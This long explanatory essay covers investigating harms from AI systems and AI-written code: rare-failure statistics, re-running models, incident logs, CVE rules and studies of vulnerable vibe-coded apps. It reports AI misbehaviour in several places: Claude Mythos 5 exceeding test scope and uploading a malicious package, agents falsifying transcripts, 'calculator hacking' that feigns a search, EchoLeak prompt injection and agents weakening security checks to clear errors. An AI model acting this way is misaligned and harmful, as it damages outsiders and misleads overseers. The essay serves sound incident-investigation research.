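Failures among a single generator's programs can also share a trigger. If a phone update restarts a million phones overnight, it might cause 30 double doses by morning. A weekly test that treats those as 30 independent events could raise an alarm about a generator whose programs are no worse than before. Investigators should therefore record what triggered each failure and analyse those that share a trigger as a batch.

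### Versions that disappear too soon

Suppose an app that answers questions about medicines gets 20,000 questions a week, and its developer replaces the underlying model every six weeks. Each version answers 120,000 questions. If one answer in 100,000 causes serious harm, there is only a 12% chance of seeing at least three cases before the version is replaced. A 95% chance would require 630,000 answers, which is more than five versions produce.

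Investigators can pool data from consecutive versions of a model only if the versions behave alike. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 types of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 types changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Pooling the two versions would be reasonable for harassing content, which rose by only 13%, but misleading for hateful content, which more than doubled, from 17.8 to 39.0 cases per 100,000 answers.

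Even a single version may change over time. For the typical type of misbehaviour, rates varied more during one version's time in service than between consecutive versions, although the largest changes were between versions. OpenAI also updated the system prompt while a version was in use, which may explain some of the variation. Because a generator includes its instructions, some of these versions were several generators.

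The best available remedy is to collect data on a new model's behaviour before release. Williams and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write another. They then use an AI grader to count misbehaviour in the new answers. This method can test the model in hundreds of thousands of realistic uses.

For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But its predictions of GPT-5.4's actual rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2, though they were better for eight of the 11 types that changed most. The team had improved the method after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the results, so these were not pure forecasts.

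The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the true figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix.

This method can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues calculated that an audit of about 700,000 samples could rule out new types of misbehaviour only if they occurred at a rate above about one in 35,000, assuming the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

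### When people at risk choose the product

Suppose 4% of frail people fall in a given month, compared with 1% of everyone else. Frail people make up 60% of the owners of complicated reminder programs and 20% of the owners of simple ones. Even if no program has a fault, 2.8% of the owners of complicated programs will fall and 1.6% of the owners of simple ones, so complicated programs would appear to raise the risk by 75%.

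Investigators can correct for this by comparing frail owners with other frail owners, much as FDA adjusted for patients' illnesses when it compared dabigatran with warfarin. The request often includes relevant details, such as how many medicines the user takes. If two versions both seem safe enough to offer, an AI company can also assign users to them at random, which regulators can rarely arrange once a drug is on sale. Random assignment balances even the differences between users that nobody recorded.

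Age is an obvious characteristic to adjust for. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes monitoring AI systems against separate baselines for different stages of life, from early childhood to old age. Williams and Scurrell point out that a jump in conversation length might mean healthy interest among adults but growing dependency among teenagers, and an average over all users would hide the difference.

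Analyzing each age group separately makes a harm easier to detect when it is concentrated in one group. Suppose people over 65 make up 5% of users and their risk doubles from 1% to 2%. The overall risk rises only to 1.05%, and detecting that takes about 640,000 people before the change and as many after it. Detecting the increase within the older group takes about 2,300 people in each period, which a service with 46,000 users would have. Testing six age groups separately raises the chance of a false alarm, but a stricter threshold to compensate still requires only about 3,600 older people in each period.

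Separate baselines do not, however, help detect a fault that is scattered across programs regardless of the owner's age. If one program in 1,000 is dangerous, investigators would need about 660,000 people over 65 to detect the fault in that group alone. Age baselines also require companies to know their users' ages. Williams and Scurrell have not yet tested their framework, and warn that differences between age groups may partly reflect the technology each generation grew up with.

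### Harms with more than one cause

Ruth took a second tablet because the program lost its list, her phone restarted and she trusted the alarm. Suppose 10% of reminder programs have that fault, 10% of phones restart at a bad moment in a given month, and half of owners would take the second tablet. If these are independent, five owners in 1,000 take a double dose for this reason that month. Correcting the code, preventing the restarts or persuading owners to check their pill boxes would each prevent all five cases. No statistic can divide the five cases into a share due to the software and a share due to the user, because each case needed both.

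The practical remedy is to test combinations of conditions. Ten conditions, such as a restart, a clock change and a second phone, make 45 pairs to try on each program. For 1,000 programs, that is 45,000 tests, which computers can run.

Agents are harder to test because their actions affect outside systems. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated conversations that screen customer-service agents before release. The simulation can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed attempts to use tools. But it replaces any tool that would change something with a stand-in that returns plausible responses, so the simulation doesn't test lasting changes or side effects and might pass an agent that refunds a customer twice.

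Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools, using records of the original session and a copy of the code from that time. When a judging model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These were coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and the company had complete copies of the code. By contrast, when an agent negotiates with a shop on someone's behalf, much of the relevant information stays on the shop's computers.

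### Harms that appear late or not at all

An AI-written backup program might skip a folder of family photos for years before the owner needs the backup. If 5% of laptops fail each year, only about 13 of 1,000 owners whose programs have this fault would discover it in the first three months. By the time enough owners had complained to reveal the fault, the generator might have been replaced several times.

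Medicine handles late harms with long follow-up, such as the 15-year studies of CAR T-cell therapy. With software, testing for the fault is often quicker than waiting for the harm. An engineer can restore a backup on the first day and see whether the photos are there. Slow changes in people are harder to detect. Williams and Scurrell give the examples of dependency and lost skills, which build up over months of use and can't appear in a test of individual answers, so researchers have to follow the same users over time.

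Some victims never learn that they were harmed. Suppose 2% of a million reminder programs send their owner's list of medicines to a public web address. That is 20,000 leaks, but if only one affected owner in 10,000 notices and reports it, there will be two reports. Under the formula given earlier, two reports can never raise the information component's lower bound above zero. A small inspection is far more useful for a common harm that people rarely notice. An engineer who inspects 150 of these programs, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding at least one with the leak.

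Plausible wrong answers call for the same approach, but the inspector must be able to recognise them. A user who sees a correct sum has no reason to suspect calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues could detect it because their grader could see the model's reasoning. Because calculator hacking is rare, even a good grader that wrongly flags only one sound answer in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for every 35 real cases, so people would have to check what it flags.

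### Testing for a drop in performance

Companies and hospitals could also check regularly whether a system is getting worse. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. They recommend formal tests with known error rates instead of occasional manual checks.

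One proposal uses two kinds of test. The first compares the data a system receives now with the data it received before release. It might show that a hospital's patients have become older. This test can give an early warning because it doesn't require knowing whether the system's answers were right, but a change in patients doesn't necessarily mean more errors. The second checks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin.

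Suppose a diagnostic model's accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, and the hospital will tolerate a drop of 1 percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the drop exceeds this limit, the hospital needs about 1,900 cases from before the drop and 1,900 from after, all with known correct diagnoses. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers like these are often late, expensive or unavailable. They suggest substitutes, such as readmission to hospital within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days, but a substitute can become less reliable over time.

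Somebody would have to check whether each reminder program works. At 15 minutes per program, checking 1,900 would take 475 hours. Dangerous faults are also much rarer than diagnostic errors, so detecting an increase from one dangerous program in 1,000 to two in 1,000 would take about 18,500 programs in each period, even with no allowance for a tolerable decline.

Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to predictive models and say it doesn't yet cover generative AI, whose outputs vary at random and may contain invented information. The tests also assume that cases within each period are independent, which isn't true of programs from the same generator. The approach could still work for a narrow question that a computer can answer, such as whether a program retains confirmed doses after a restart. Engineers could run that check on 18,500 programs, but it would detect only the fault they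 had chosen to test for.

### Which group does one program belong to?

Imagine that investigators had solved all these problems and knew the exact rate of double doses in every group they could define. Ruth might then ask how dangerous her own program was in the month before she fell. It belonged to several groups:

| Group | Owners who take a double dose in a month |
|---|---|
| Reminder programs from the same generator | 1% |
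| Reminder programs owned by people over 70 | 3% |
| Programs that keep doses in temporary memory | 6% |
| Programs that have worked for 30 days | 0.5% |

All four figures could be correct, and the data don't determine which one is the risk of Ruth's program. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It is usually seen as a problem for defining probability as a frequency within a group. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, unless they are too uninformative to guide decisions.

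Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. On this view, Ruth's program has a 1% risk given that it came from this generator and a 6% risk given how it stores doses, but no single overall risk. This removes the apparent contradiction between the figures, but Hájek concedes that people must still decide which one to act on.

Choosing the narrowest group with enough data does not always settle which rate to use. The groups "people over 70" and "temporary memory" overlap, but neither contains the other, and there may be too few programs that belong to both to estimate a rate. The narrowest group contains only Ruth's program. Doctors face the same difficulty when they apply trial results to one patient. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller suggested treating the probability in such cases as the doctor's degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem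 and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the real problem, which is deciding which objective considerations should determine that belief.

Small differences between cases can greatly change how an AI model behaves. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping roughly the same meaning. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings. A single rate for requests of this kind would not describe the risk from either wording.

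The problem is less serious for someone who has to make many predictions. Suppose one analyst predicts each program's risk from its generator, and another from how it stores doses. For 2,000 programs, the first predicts a 1% risk and the second 6%. If about 120 of the owners take a double dose, the first analyst was wrong about that group and can correct the model. Repeating this removes large disagreements about large groups, but the analysts can still disagree about Ruth.

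A group's rate also doesn't show how the risk is distributed within the group. If ten of 1,000 owners take a double dose in a month, every program might carry a 1% risk, or ten programs might fail every month while the other 990 are safe. A second month of data would distinguish these possibilities, because the same ten owners would take a double dose again if only their programs were faulty, but probably none of them would if every program carried a 1% risk.

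## Can a single case show that the AI caused the harm?

An engineer can test whether Ruth's program loses the record of a dose without knowing the rate across a group. The engineer can copy the program onto a spare phone, confirm a dose, restart the phone and see whether the alarm rings again. Doctors also sometimes accept that a product caused harm after seeing only a few cases, or even one.

### When a few cases are enough

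Thalidomide left many babies with hands or feet that grew almost directly from the trunk, a malformation that hardly ever occurs without the drug. Suppose its background rate is one baby in 100,000. A hospital that delivers 2,000 babies a year would expect one case every 50 years, and the chance of three in a single year would be about one in 760,000. Suppose also that all three mothers took the same drug, which 5% of pregnant women take. The chance of that happening by coincidence is one in 8,000. A harm that is almost unknown without the product is a *signature harm*. Daniel's rash is not one, because rashes are so common that three of them would prove nothing.

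A close link in time can also be convincing, as when a patient reacts immediately after an injection. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of reaction that one well-documented case can establish even without evidence from timing or rechallenge. The last column of this table suggests counterparts for AI:

| Evidence | Medical example | Possible AI counterpart |
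|---|---|---|
| The injury contains the product | A kidney stone made of the drug triamterene | Malware installed under a package name that the model invented |
| The place or pattern of injury points to the product | Tissue damage where a chemotherapy drug leaked from a vein | An unwanted purchase on a card that only the agent could use |
| A test reproduces the harm | Skin that reacts to a drug and ultraviolet light together | A program that rings again whenever the phone restarts |
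| The patient has the product's own microbe | An infection with the live bacteria in a BCG treatment | A dangerous sentence copied word for word from a chat into a care plan |

Such evidence can mislead. A stone that contains only a little triamterene may have formed for another reason, and a few CAR T cells in a tumour don't show that the tumour grew from them. Aronson and Hauben add that researchers still need other data to find out how common the reaction is.

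Few harms from AI are signature harms in themselves. People took double doses of medication long before AI-generated reminder programs existed, so the distinctive evidence is more likely to be in the program's code or log than in the injury.

### A poisoning without a conversation log

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to hospital because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper end of the normal range. Bromide poisoning was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, but it became rare after the FDA eliminated that use. The man said he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting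 ChatGPT.

The blood test left little doubt that bromide had made him ill. ChatGPT's role is much less certain, because the doctors had no log of the conversation and didn't know whether he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't show what ChatGPT told him. According to the case report, the swap he read about was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

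An investigator has to establish both that the system produced the output and that the output led to the injury, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### How to investigate one program

For Ruth's fall, an investigation could go as follows:

1. Preserve the evidence. The investigator copies the program and its stored data before Ruth deletes it or asks the AI to repair it, and notes when the phone restarted. The AI company sets aside the conversation in which she requested the program, so that routine deletion doesn't remove it. Someone counts the tablets left in the packet, since one too few would support her account of a double dose.
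2. Identify the generator. The company provides the exact model version, the system prompt, the tools and settings such as *temperature*, which controls how much the model's answers vary. It also provides anything the model had remembered from Ruth's earlier conversations.
3. Test the program. The engineer confirms a dose and restarts the phone, then repeats the test without the restart. If the alarm rings again only after a restart, the engineer has found the trigger and can look for the cause in the code.
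4. Re-run the generator many times on exactly the same inputs, and give every new program the same restart test.
5. Change one element at a time, such as the model version, an instruction or the user's history, and re-run it again.

Testing Ruth's program settles whether it had the fault. Re-running the generator shows how often it makes the same mistake, and changing the generator's parts helps explain why.

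### Two hundred re-runs

Re-running the model is the AI counterpart of rechallenge. Daniel had one accidental rechallenge, and no doctor would deliberately repeat it. But a model can write 200 reminder programs without hurting anyone, as long as nobody relies on them. Investigators need many programs because the results vary. Even if 23% of programs have a fault, a batch of ten has about a 7% chance of containing no faulty ones.

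Aronson and Hauben note that a positive rechallenge is stronger evidence when the patient doesn't know which treatment is which. Similarly, the engineers who test the programs should not know which model version wrote each one.

In this invented example, the investigators submit Ruth's request 200 times, and 46 of the programs lose her confirmed doses after a restart. They then switch to the previous model version and change nothing else. Only two of 200 programs have the fault. The rates are 23% and 1%, so the share of faulty programs that the new version accounts for is:

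(23% − 1%) / 23% = 96%

The previous version would have produced about two faulty programs in 200 runs, so about 44 of the 46 are extra. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 99%, because it depends on only two failures from the previous version.

The calculation assumes that the re-runs are independent and reproduce the conditions of Ruth's original request. It also assumes that the previous version is the right comparison. If Ruth would otherwise have used a well-tested app without this fault, the AI-written program accounts for all of the risk from the fault. If she would have relied on her memory, she might have taken double doses more often.

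The 96% is also only a lower bound on the chance that the previous version would have given Ruth a sound program. That version wrote sound programs 99% of the time, so if its failures were unrelated to the new version's, her chance would have been 99%. It would have been 96% only if the new version also failed every time the previous one did.

Suppose the investigators then change other elements, starting each time from the original conditions:

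| Change | Faulty programs out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Use the previous model version | 2 |
| Remove the app's instruction to "keep programs short" | 9 |
| Remove Ruth's earlier conversations | 44 |
| Add "even if my phone restarts" to her request | 0 |

Ruth's history made no detectable difference, since chance could easily explain a gap of two. By the same formula, the instruction accounts for 80% of the faulty programs. This figure and the new version's 96% add up to more than 100% because most of the faults required both the instruction and the new version, so the company could prevent most of them by changing either one. A more precise request would also have worked, but re-runs can't show whether anyone should expect a 71-year-old to think of phone restarts.

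Agents are riskier to re-run because they act on the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. A single run would probably have shown nothing wrong, but repeating the test put more outsiders at risk. Investigators can avoid this risk by disconnecting the agent and simulating the systems it would use, but the re-run then differs from the original event.

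### When the original conditions are gone

A developer may have retired the model by the time somebody reports a harm. If a newer version doesn't make the same mistake, that is little evidence of what the old one did. Even if the old model still runs, its memory of the user may have changed. If an agent misread a shop's refund policy and the shop has since rewritten the page, a re-run will test how the agent reads the new policy.

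In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe what developers should keep so that investigators can reconstruct an event. They want incident reports to include the exact model and system version, and settings such as temperature and the *random seed*, a number that helps reproduce random choices. Developers should also keep complete logs of each component's inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning. They should record the state of tools, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent's actions.

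Some of this information is not in the log. If an agent works in a browser, the saved images may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The user may be the only person who knows which permissions and accounts the agent had.

Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. OpenAI and Anthropic let some approved customers opt out of storage. Ruth's program worked for 30 days before it failed, so a log of her request kept for 30 days would have expired at about the time she fell.

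Keeping all logs indefinitely would be costly and would expose private conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for a default period and extend it when an event needs investigation. Developers could also keep logs longer for riskier uses, such as financial decisions or agents with access to a user's accounts. This would help with harms that appear late only if developers had identified the use as risky in advance, which they might not do for a reminder program.

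Investigators can't assume that every log is accurate, either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which studied OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

### What caused the agent's mistake?

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training and system prompt. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, tools and information. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

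Suppose an agent orders two televisions instead of one. The shop's page timed out after the first order (a contextual factor), the agent assumed the order had failed (a cognitive error), and its software had no check for duplicate purchases (a system factor). An investigator who had only the receipt could not identify any of these causes.

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows that without logs, investigators may be unable to tell why an AI system failed. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations might require different fixes. To choose between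 them, investigators would need the email, the model's reasoning and records of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommended activity logs for tracing harm to its source. Investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents if one continues another's work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that security reports describe an agent's tools, its effects on the computer's operating system, and who delegated what to it. Delegation matters because an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user. The agent has then worked as designed, and re-running it would reproduce the harm without revealing a malfunction.

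### From the output to the injury

Even perfect logs and re-runs are evidence only about the system. Suppose Ruth also had an ear infection that made her dizzy, and her doctor puts the chance that the second tablet caused her fall at 70%. If there is a 96% chance that the previous model version would not have given her the faulty program, the chance that the new version caused her fall is about 0.96 × 0.70, or 67%, assuming the two judgements are independent. Because nobody can repeat Ruth's morning 200 times, the doctor's estimate is also much less certain than the engineers'.

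This problem is hardest with conversations. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. They say it remains unclear to what extent such cases involve a new illness or the worsening of an existing one. An investigator could resend her messages to see how the chatbot tends to answer, but could not test whether she would have developed delusions if its answers had been different.

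Other records can strengthen the evidence that the AI caused the harm. If the man with bromide poisoning had saved a conversation that recommended sodium bromide and had ordered it minutes later, his doctors could have been much more confident that the advice influenced him. If he had placed the order before the conversation, that influence would have been less likely. The causal chain is shorter for an agent that acts without asking, because no human decision comes between the output and its effect.

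### An investigation that overturned its first explanation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

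Anthropic initially suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models often wrote this in their reasoning. To test this explanation, researchers returned to particular points in the Mythos 5 log, changed the evidence and let the model continue from there.

One of these points came just before the model committed to uploading the package. In about 11% of re-runs with the original evidence, the model acknowledged that the target might be real. With stronger evidence, it did so in 88% of re-runs, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. A mistaken belief therefore could not fully explain its behaviour, and Anthropic withdrew its earlier interpretation. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, in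 22% of re-runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The researchers also tried reminding the model which systems were in scope for its task. It stopped at once in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to continue.

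In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When researchers re-ran the incident from earlier points, the model usually continued attacking. The original log was accurate, but it gave too favourable a picture of the model's usual behaviour.

These experiments had weaknesses. Another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems, and the log still contained the earlier harmful actions, which may have encouraged more of them. In a simulated version of the whole scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic examined the training data but found no single root cause. Re-runs can show which conditions make a behaviour more likely without showing how the model acquired it.

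Anthropic was investigating its own product, though it also agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an independent investigation. METR wants outsiders to lead or thoroughly review inquiries into the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These outside investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months, and suggests that shorter initial inquiries could establish the basic facts.

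### How aviation learns from one crash

Air accident investigators routinely draw lessons from single events. In January 2008 a Boeing 777 came down short of the runway at London's Heathrow Airport after both engines failed to respond to demands for more thrust. Investigators suspected ice in the fuel system, but any ice had melted before they could look for it. Their laboratory tests showed that ice could collect in the fuel pipes, break loose and block the heat exchangers that warm the fuel. The engine maker redesigned the heat exchanger without waiting for enough crashes to calculate a rate.

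The investigators had flight recorders and could test the same kind of equipment the aircraft had used. Someone investigating an AI system without logs or access to the original model has neither advantage. Other aircraft had the same heat exchangers, so one investigation could protect passengers on all of them. Investigators who found a flaw in an AI-written program would also have to scan other existing programs for it, because correcting the generator does not repair them.

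Aviation investigators also look beyond the last mistake. Ezell and colleagues cite aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision and the organisation. For Ruth, the unsafe act was taking a second tablet, and the conditions included the restart and the false alarm. An investigator might also ask why nobody had tested the program with a restart, which concerns supervision, and why the AI company let its model write medication reminders without requiring that test, which concerns the organisation.

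## What has tracking faults in AI-written software found?

Software security, like aviation, has a way to turn one discovery into a warning for many people. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone could exploit to see or change data without permission, or to stop a system from working. When someone finds one in a web browser, an authorised organisation gives it a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, in a format like CVE-2025-48757, and publishes a record that names the affected versions. Anyone who runs the browser can then check whether they need an update.

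A separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes types of fault. CWE-863, for example, covers programs that incorrectly check whether a user has permission to do something. The same CWE number may apply to thousands of unrelated products, whereas a CVE identifies one flaw in particular products.

### Which programs can get a CVE?

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on August 25, 2026. They don't let organisations accept or refuse a flaw solely because it involves AI, but some of the other rules matter a great deal for unique programs:

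| Where the flaw is | What the rules provide |
|---|---|
| A program that was never publicly available | Normally no CVE |
| A service that runs only on its provider's computers | A CVE, with a tag for hosted services |
| Several products that share the faulty code | One CVE for all of them |
| Several products with the same mistake in separately written code | Normally one CVE each |
| A product with insecure default settings | Usually a CVE |
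| A product that no longer receives fixes | A CVE, with the tag "unsupported-when-assigned" |

Flaws in hosted services became eligible fairly recently. Under an older procedure described by NIST, the US standards agency, a flaw confined to one website did not qualify.

Ruth's reminder program would not qualify either. Nobody else could ever obtain it, and although a double dose of blood-pressure medicine is a serious harm, the fault behind it gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

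Public programs can qualify for CVE records, but the CVE system suits them poorly if AI wrote each one separately. If a model makes the same mistake in 1,000 public apps and writes the code differently each time, the rules call for 1,000 CVEs. Each record has to name a product and cite a public description of the flaw, and few people will do that work for an app with a dozen users. Records also don't have to include who or what wrote the faulty code.

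### Tracing a flaw back to an AI tool

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tries to supply that missing fact for software whose code history is public. Suppose a photo-sharing app has a flaw that lets strangers open private albums. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* describes the method, the team would proceed as follows:

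1. Start from a public advisory about the flaw.
2. Find the change that fixed it. Programmers usually keep a project's history as a series of *commits*, each of which records the altered lines, the author and a short message.
3. Work back to the commit that introduced the flaw. A standard technique called SZZ, which *Between the Commits* (2026) explains, looks up the commit that last changed the repaired lines.
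4. Check that earlier commit for marks left by any of about 50 AI tools, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address.
5. Have AI agents examine the project's history and judge whether the AI-written code contributed to the flaw.

Tracing a fault back to its source is harder when the fix only adds code, such as a missing permission check, because there is no faulty line to look up. The final judgement can also be wrong. The dashboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the verifier of its recent cases and includes a warning that results may contain errors.

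The team had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories by March 20, 2026, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of them as critical and 25 as high severity. About 18 of the 74 dated from 2025. The team counted six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in the first 20 days of March. A later version of the dashboard, with data to March 24, lists 78 cases among 46,831 advisories.

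The monthly count would have risen even if AI-written code had stayed equally safe, because people were publishing far more of it. The rise therefore doesn't show that AI tools were getting worse at writing safe code.

### Why 74 is neither a total nor a rate

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. Zhao bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security advisories and appears to rely heavily on vibe coding. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there because OpenClaw's developers had removed most of the AI tools' marks. The estimate is rough, because other projects may remove fewer marks or use less AI.

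The method also needs a fix to start from, and only 24% of the advisories on the March 24 dashboard had one. If the owner of a faulty app has abandoned it, nobody writes the fix that would lead investigators to the cause. Flaws that nobody has published don't appear at all.

The team found evidence of AI involvement in 74 of 43,849 advisories, or 0.17%. The share of flaws that AI caused may be higher, because AI may also have contributed to flaws where the team found no such evidence. Zhao notes that one tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. If flaws were spread evenly across commits, 4% of the advisories would be about 1,750. Taken literally, the Radar's count would mean that AI-written code is more than 20 times safer than average, which Zhao doesn't find credible.

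Missing marks probably explain much of that gap, and delay may explain some of it. An advisory published in 2026 can concern code written years earlier, before coding agents existed. To calculate a real rate, researchers would need a measure of exposure, such as the amount of AI-written code in use and how long people had used it.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It found that commits by three AI agents preceded a bug fix by a human only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as chance would predict. However, developers seem to have given these agents mostly bug-fixing and maintenance work, so the result doesn't show that AI writes safer code than people do on the same tasks.

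### Why tools that sign their work look worse

Of the 35 cases in March, the team attributed 27 to Claude Code, four to GitHub Copilot, two to Devin and one each to Aether and Cursor. Claude Code is very widely used, but it also "always leaves a signature", Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine, whereas the suggestions Copilot makes as a programmer types leave no trace.

Suppose two tools each introduce 100 flaws. If one signs 90% of its commits and the other signs 10%, the Radar could find 90 flaws from the first and 10 from the second. The company behind the first tool could improve its apparent record by removing the signature, but that would make everyone's code harder to investigate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* recommends a standard mark for AI-written commits. If every tool used it, honest companies would no longer be at a disadvantage.

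The Georgia Tech team hopes to recognise AI-written code without any marks. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), software learned from 33,580 proposed changes to tell five agents apart, and scored 97.2% on a measure that combines missed cases and false matches. Every change in that test came from an agent, so it didn't measure whether the software could tell agents' work from people's. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tried to do that with commits after removing the signatures. Most of the useful evidence was in the commit message and the size of the change, not in the code itself. A person who rewrites the message would therefore remove much of that evidence, and a program like Ruth's may have no commits to examine.

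False matches are also a problem because AI commits are still a minority. If 4% of commits come from an agent, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of human commits, more than half of the commits it flags will be human-written.

### Testing apps that are already online

Researchers can also look for flaws without waiting for an advisory. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, such as a settings folder or a line naming Lovable as the author. They kept projects that AI had started and in which it had written at least 90% of both the commits and the code. This left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web apps. The team randomly picked 200 of the 984 web apps that were online.

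AI agents audited each app's code four times, using two tools and two sets of security guidance. Another agent then tried harmless attacks on the live sites, and a flaw counted only if two researchers agreed it was exploitable. This reduced 11,150 raw reports, many of them duplicates, to 1,186 flaws. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical severity. Two outside experts who audited 20 of the projects found nothing the team had missed.

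The most common problem, found in 64% of the apps, was broken access control, which let people reach data or functions they had no right to use. In 54%, an attacker could insert commands or code through a form or another input, and 51.5% had faults in how they checked users' identities. One app went online without password checking, and its login code contained a note to add it later and, until then, to "just log them in".

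Deng and colleagues also worked out how each flaw arose. In 55.5% of cases, the AI had broken a security rule the user hadn't mentioned, such as the need to check permissions on the server. In 9.3%, it had applied a protection in one place but not in others. For example, one agent added a key check for new functions but left 11 older ones open. Another 8.4% came from repairs that made an error disappear by weakening a security control.

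The 91% figure applies to open-source apps that are online and carry clear traces of two AI tools. Private apps might be safer because fewer people can reach them, or less safe because nobody else sees their code. An exploitable flaw also doesn't mean anyone has stolen data.

Red Access, an Israeli security company, ran a larger but less careful search. According to WIRED, as quoted by Slashdot, the company used ordinary Google and Bing searches to look through the web addresses where four services host their customers' apps. It found 380,000 publicly accessible pages and files. About 5,000 appeared to belong to companies, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data, according to The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026). Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) confirmed several, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

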